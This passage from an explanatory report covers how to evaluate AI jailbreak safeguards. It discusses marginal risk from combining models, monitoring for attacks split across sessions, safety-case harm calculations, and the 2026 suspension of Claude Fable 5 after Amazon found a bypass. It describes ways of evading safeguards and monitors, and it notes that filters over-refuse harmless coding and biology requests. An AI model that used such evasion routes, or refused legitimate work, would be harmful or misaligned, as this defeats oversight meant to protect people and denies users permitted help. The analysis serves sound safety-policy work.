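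### Whether a developer must answer for other companies' models

A developer can reasonably object that it can't see what users send to other companies' models, and can't withdraw those models or repair their safeguards. Its own model may have given only harmless answers, so a rule that held the developer responsible for every attack combining its model with others could count against almost any capable model.

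The reply is that deciding whether to release a model means judging how much risk the release would add, which depends on what attackers already have. Jones and colleagues cite earlier arguments for measuring this *marginal risk* and say it could be large even for a model that never gives a harmful answer.

Their figures also show that a model's measured gain depends on which models came before it. The best weak model alone succeeded 25% of the time. Adding Claude 3 Haiku raised the best available rate to 42%, a gain of 17 points, and then adding Opus raised it to 50%, a gain of 8. If Opus had come first, it would have added 24 points and Haiku none. Anthropic made both models, but if two rival companies had made them, each could point to the other's model and claim to have added little, even though the two releases together had raised attackers' success rate by 24 points. Developers should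 therefore publish the best success rate with their model included, as well as the increase.

A developer can test how attackers might combine its models with a competitor's, even though it cannot fix the competitor's safeguards. It can download the strongest open-weight models and try them alongside its own, as an attacker would. It can also include the models that are cheapest to jailbreak, since FAR.AI found that the cost varies roughly a hundredfold between models. Government institutes that already test several companies' models are better placed to try combinations of closed models. Jones and colleagues recommend repeating these tests for as long as a model is in use, because any new release could make a new combination dangerous.

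### What it costs to watch whole histories

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and most of the users it covers have done nothing wrong. At the 1.47% false-alarm rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly flag 14,700 of them. If attackers ran 100 campaigns that day and the monitor detected 66, reviewers would face more than 200 wrongly flagged conversations for each campaign detected. Real attacks may be much rarer, which would make the ratio worse.

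Some flags are hard to classify as right or wrong. Pramod and colleagues wrote versions of their harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most of the models they used as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. Such flags are unnecessary if their purpose is to stop harm, because the agent had already refused, but they may be correct if the purpose is to find people who are attempting misuse.

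Monitoring across sessions also requires the developer to keep records. If it deletes them after 30 days and an attacker sends one of eight fragments each week, the monitor will never have more than five to examine together. Keeping conversations for longer fixes this but exposes more private material if someone steals or misuses the records.

Magnet suggests a partial solution, since an AI developer could keep the list of components each user has obtained and delete the conversations. But the list would amount to a kind of accusation, which a user would find hard to contest without the conversations. Magnet also never removes a component from the list, so a web developer who builds login pages and email tools over several years could resemble someone assembling a fraud kit.

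Identity checks would make it harder to open many accounts, but Sun and colleagues note that the checks also reduce users' access and privacy. A developer could limit both effects by requiring checks only for the functions where a divided task could do the most harm.

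## Deciding on release and when to test again

If testers find that defeating a model's safeguards costs about $15,000, the developer still has to decide whether that is high enough to release the model. That depends on how many attackers would pay, how much harm they could do with the model's help, and how quickly the developer would notice and repair a break. A safety case puts these judgements into one argument that other people can check. It covers only a stated use, so a safety case for selling a model to vetted companies doesn't justify selling it to everyone.

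### From attack effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues work through an example about novices, whom they define as individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They measure effort in time. Experts estimate how many attempts novices make each year (a), how much damage a successful attempt does on average (D), and how long novices are willing to keep working. If p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds, and f(t) describes how common attempts of each length are, the expected harm per year is

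R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with it. The difference is the harm the release adds, which the developer compares with a limit set beforehand.

Safeguards lower R by making each attempt take longer. Suppose a novice with an unrestricted model would have a 10% chance of success after 60 days, and getting the necessary requests past the safeguards takes another 30. The novice then needs 90 days to reach 10%, and some novices will give up first. In general, if a novice would make Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r of them past the safeguards, then

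p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q).

The red team measures E(r). Clymer and colleagues also suggest a way to include the effect of account bans without constantly interrupting the testers. The testers keep their accounts, but whenever the system would have closed one, the developer adds the time an attacker would need to get another. A second team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. OpenAI could have used this method in its 2025 tests with AISI, which did not measure the effect of bans.

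The other inputs come from capability evaluations and expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is mainly useful for showing which assumptions the decision depends on.

### Two prices and two kinds of attacker

The same reasoning works with money. The example below compares a $300 jailbreak with a $15,000 one. The first price is close to the query cost of AISI's automated attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the second is close to the lower limit FAR.AI published for the models it could not break. All other figures are invented.

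| Assumption | Lone actors | Well-funded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number considering an attack each year | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share who would pay $300 | 60% | 100% |
| Share who would pay $1,800 | 40% | 100% |
| Share who would pay $15,000 | 2% | 90% |
| Share who would pay $90,000 | 0% | 50% |
| Chance of success added by the model's help | 1 percentage point | 10 percentage points |
| Harm from a successful attack | $1 million | $50 million |

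Suppose also that an attack takes 60 days and needs a working jailbreak throughout. If the developer blocks each jailbreak after ten days, the attacker has to find six, which raises the total price from $300 to $1,800 or from $15,000 to $90,000.

| Price of one jailbreak | Repair | Total price | Added harm per year, lone actors | Added harm per year, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | none within 60 days | $300 | $6 million | $100 million |
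| $300 | every 10 days | $1,800 | $4 million | $100 million |
| $15,000 | none within 60 days | $15,000 | $0.2 million | $90 million |
| $15,000 | every 10 days | $90,000 | none | $50 million |

Without repairs, raising the price of a jailbreak fiftyfold removes 97% of the harm from lone actors but only 10% of the harm from groups. Fast repair makes little difference when jailbreaks are cheap, because even six of them cost little. When each one costs $15,000, fast repair cuts the harm from groups by almost half.

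A developer that limits harm to $10 million a year could release the model at either price if lone actors were the only concern. With the groups included, the harm exceeds that limit in every row, so the developer would need a measure other than a slightly better filter, such as offering the most dangerous functions only to customers whose identity it has checked.

The result for groups depends heavily on how much the model adds to what they can already do. If they have good alternatives, and the model therefore raises their chance of success by one percentage point instead of ten, the harm from groups falls to between $5 million and $10 million. Attacking the safeguards can't show which figure is right, so the developer has to compare the model's abilities with those of other available tools.

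Repairs may also help less than the table suggests. A variant of the last jailbreak may take far less effort to find than the original, and some attacks finish before any repair arrives. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated network in a median of 15.4 hours, so a repair on the tenth day would have come too late. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for repairs because, in their simulation, risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. They leave attacks that take only days as an open problem. Their method therefore suits slow projects, such as making a biological weapon, better than many cyber attacks.

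### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how much one jailbreak should count against a model that had passed its tests. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had filters that redirected requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

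Anthropic reported at launch that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Other outside testers had not found one for long tasks either, although AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, draws on Anthropic's own model card to give a more worrying account, in which AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to multi-step agent tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if AISI's method did not yet work on enough kinds of request to count as universal. Even so, a reader who saw only "no universal jailbreak" would have underestimated how close AISI had come to finding one.

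Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

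Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

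#### The government's and Amazon's accounts

Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed officials. They said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, and the administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and that the suspension would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

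Amazon said that governments often seek its advice about security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Fortune (2026) cited a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of already using the jailbreak. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If the Semafor report is true, the government had a much stronger reason to act quickly than the public evidence suggests.

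#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and that it had always expected narrow ones. It later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same.

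Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advises the Commerce Department, supported Anthropic after it showed her Amazon's research. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes ordinary defensive work on code with flaws that were either publicly known or planted by the researchers. She argues that no filter could block this work without making the model worse at repairing software. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security expert Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

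This evidence addresses only part of the government's concern. Other models could find the flaws in Amazon's test, but the researchers had chosen flaws they already knew about. The test therefore doesn't show whether Fable 5 would have used its greater skill on harder, unknown flaws when approached in the same way. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to tell how hard anyone tried to extend the technique.

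#### The terms of return

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to watch for security problems and deal with them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

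Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. According to Anthropic, which is the only public source for CAISI's view, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

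### Whether one narrow bypass refutes a pre-release finding

A narrow jailbreak refutes a claim that the safeguards block every request of a certain kind, but not a claim that thousands of hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had made the second claim and had warned at launch that jailbreaks would remain possible. But it had also described Fable 5 as "safe for general use", which an official could reasonably have understood as a broader promise.

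Part of the dispute was about what the filters were meant to block. After the model returned, Anthropic published a detailed list, which said the filters should allow many searches for flaws that other models can also find but should block exploit development. By that standard, most of what Amazon obtained was low-risk, but the single exploit demonstration looks like a real, though minor, failure of the filter. If Anthropic had published the list before launch, both sides could have checked Amazon's report against it.

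#### The case for the stricter standard

One argument for withdrawing a model after a single serious bypass is that the first report rarely shows how far the method extends. AISI extended its own jailbreak from single exchanges to long tasks within days. Amazon reported its bypass within two days of the launch, which suggests that others might be easy to find. Anthropic itself also considered the model behind Fable 5's filters too dangerous to release without them. Until officials know how serious a bypass is, they may sensibly prefer to suspend the model, because a government can reverse a suspension but not an attack on a power grid or a bank.

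#### The case for the more lenient standard

Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. Taken literally, the claim is well supported. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, and a universal jailbreak is harder to find than a narrow one. A standard that no model can meet also gives developers no reason to improve, because a model with one minor weakness fails it just as a model with no safeguards does.

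Withdrawing a model also has drawbacks. Defenders lost a tool for finding and repairing flaws, while attackers could still use other models. If a bypass gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, withdrawing the model prevents little or no harm.

Anthropic's claim is less convincing as an account of what the government wanted. Officials first demanded that the company fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and one official limited the concern to models at the level of Mythos. Applied only to those models, the rule would have delayed a few releases instead of stopping them all. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials later insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which would have been impossible. The government eventually accepted a fix that still let the technique through in up to 1% of cases.

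GPT-5.6 also makes it hard to believe that the government was applying a general rule against bypasses. OpenAI released that model in July, after AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI had worked to block each one, and officials may have considered the model less dangerous than Mythos. Still, a rule that allowed its release could hardly disqualify a model for one narrow bypass alone.

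#### A proportionate response

The more lenient standard is the better rule for deciding on release, provided that testers quickly investigate each narrow bypass. They would need to reproduce it, try to extend it to more dangerous tasks, and check whether other available models give the same help. Suppose officials believe there is a 20% chance that a bypass can be extended, and that if it can, a skilled team has a 90% chance of doing so within two days. If the team fails, the chance that the bypass can be extended falls to about 2%. During those two days, the developer could tighten its filters to send more requests to the weaker model without shutting off the stronger one for everybody.

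CNAS recommends a permanent government process for assessing jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the attacks and try them on other companies' models. They would then judge how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works on long tasks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could obtain the method. Depending on the result, the response could range from a fix to identity checks to ending public access.

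Anthropic's draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, gives more weight to what an attacker gains. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools receives the lowest rating, whatever its other features. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but one that reveals it today would score zero.

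This is a sensible way to measure harm, but it could lead a developer to dismiss an early warning. A method tested only on known flaws would score zero even if it also worked on unknown ones. The score should therefore be provisional until someone has tried the method on harder tasks. The companies drafting the scale have a commercial interest in low scores, which is a good reason to have a government institute assign the scores.

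### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

A third kind of rule sets a minimum, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, published in July 2026. A model fails this standard if known or easily discovered versions of listed jailbreaks reliably get it to help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues emphasise that passing doesn't guarantee security, but a model that fails has weaker safeguards than other developers already use.

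This makes the standard suitable for rejecting a set of safeguards but not for approving one. FAR.AI's July test found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, but that is weak evidence for or against Amazon's finding because the test was not designed to count narrow bypasses.

With a floor, outsiders can run the same test on every company's models without knowing how the safeguards work, and a developer that fails can adopt defences that others have described publicly. A floor also avoids the main problem with the stricter standard, since at least two developers' models withstood the attacks.

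Missing the floor proves that the safeguards are weak, but not that the model is dangerous. A small model with little knowledge of biology might miss the floor and still be of no use to an attacker, so the developer has to consider the result together with a capability evaluation. As developers train their models on the listed techniques, the floor will become easier to meet without real improvement, and FAR.AI plans to revise it periodically.

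An evaluator can run the minimum test first, because it is cheap, and recommend against release if a dangerous model fails it. If the model passes, the evaluator still has to test the developer's claim against adaptive attackers with a stated budget and estimate the remaining harm.

### What stricter filters cost legitimate users

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more harmful requests near the boundary but also interrupts more ordinary work. At launch, the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, users received an answer from Opus 4.8, which disrupted their work less than a refusal would have.

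Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter introduced after Amazon's report flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article that discloses a connection to Amazon's board, reports complaints that the model also refused basic biology questions after its return. Anthropic published no figure for the increase in false flags, so outsiders can't weigh it against the benefit of blocking Amazon's technique.

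In cybersecurity, false alarms can reduce safety as well as convenience. If a filter stops a programmer from finding a flaw, the flaw may remain until an attacker finds it. A developer should measure how often a stricter filter interrupts defensive work and include the resulting harm in its estimate. A filter that blocks slightly fewer attacks may do more good overall.

Monitoring has a different drawback. Anthropic requires business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days when they use Fable 5 or similarly capable models. It says it needs the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and that it won't train models on the data. Some companies may be unable to accept this for confidential work.

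### When to test again

A release decision applies to a particular model, set of safeguards and group of likely attackers. The developer needs to reconsider it when any of these changes enough to affect the result.

| Change | Why the earlier result may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It may respond differently to attacks or give more useful help | Capabilities and safeguards |
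| Changed filter or account rule | The change may open another gap or block more ordinary users | Old attacks, close variants and harmless requests |
| Newly published attack | Methods that once took experts hours may now take minutes | The published attack and variants of it |
| Cheaper models or tools | The same budget buys more attempts | The cost of the best known attacks, followed by a new search |
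| Greater capability from better tools or training | Each successful jailbreak may cause more harm | The model without safeguards, then the estimate of harm |

Even a price cut can weaken a safety case. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices 20% below those of Fable 5.1, so an attack that costs $15,000 in usage fees on the older version would cost $12,000 on the newer one if it needed the same number of requests. That alone may not justify another month of red-teaming, but the developer would have to revise a safety case that depends on the attack costing at least $14,000.

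Anthropic's figure of 99% applies to the specific technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the new filter handles variants.

Some changes justify weaker safeguards. When widely available models match an ability that a filter restricts, a jailbreak adds less to what attackers can do, and the filter's interference with legitimate users may become the larger concern. Developers therefore have reason to keep comparing their models' abilities with those of widely available models, even if nobody has reported a new attack.

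Clymer and colleagues would test continuously instead of waiting for such events. In their example, red-teamers can spend months searching for new methods, follow social media, and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice might. The safety case covers only the next month, so the developer has to keep renewing the evidence. Continuous testing is expensive, and a small developer might reasonably combine a fixed schedule with the triggers in the table instead, since a schedule alone could leave a published jailbreak untested for weeks.

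### Finding and repairing breaks after release

Continued testing reduces harm only if someone acts on the results. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer uses newly discovered jailbreaks to update its model and filters every 24 hours. It pays outsiders for reports and buys jailbreaks that are on sale for less than a novice might spend. If repairs don't bring the risk down within a month, it restricts access to the model. Clymer and colleagues also recommend practising the response before release, which would show whether the promised repair times are realistic.

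After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

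Those exclusions weaken any safety case that depends on fixing jailbreaks quickly. A researcher who finds a jailbreak but has nowhere to report it may publish it or keep it private, and the developer may learn of it too late. An evaluator should ask how long the developer took to confirm recent reports and fix the jailbreaks, and should use those times to estimate harm instead of the times in the developer's policy.

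### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice comes closest to a general duty to test and audit safeguards. It requires adversarial testing and outside evaluators, but signing it is voluntary.

In the Fable 5 case, the US government used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company had no stated test to pass to get its models back. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed those powers for AI systems that customers use over the internet.

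In its agreement with the government, Anthropic committed to earlier government testing and to sharing new safeguards. That agreement doesn't bind other developers, and the industry standard that Anthropic proposes would be voluntary. Anthropic also called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, and for a transparent legal process through which the government could block unsafe releases. Such a law would need to specify who may run the tests, what counts as failing, and which changes to a model or its safeguards require a new test.
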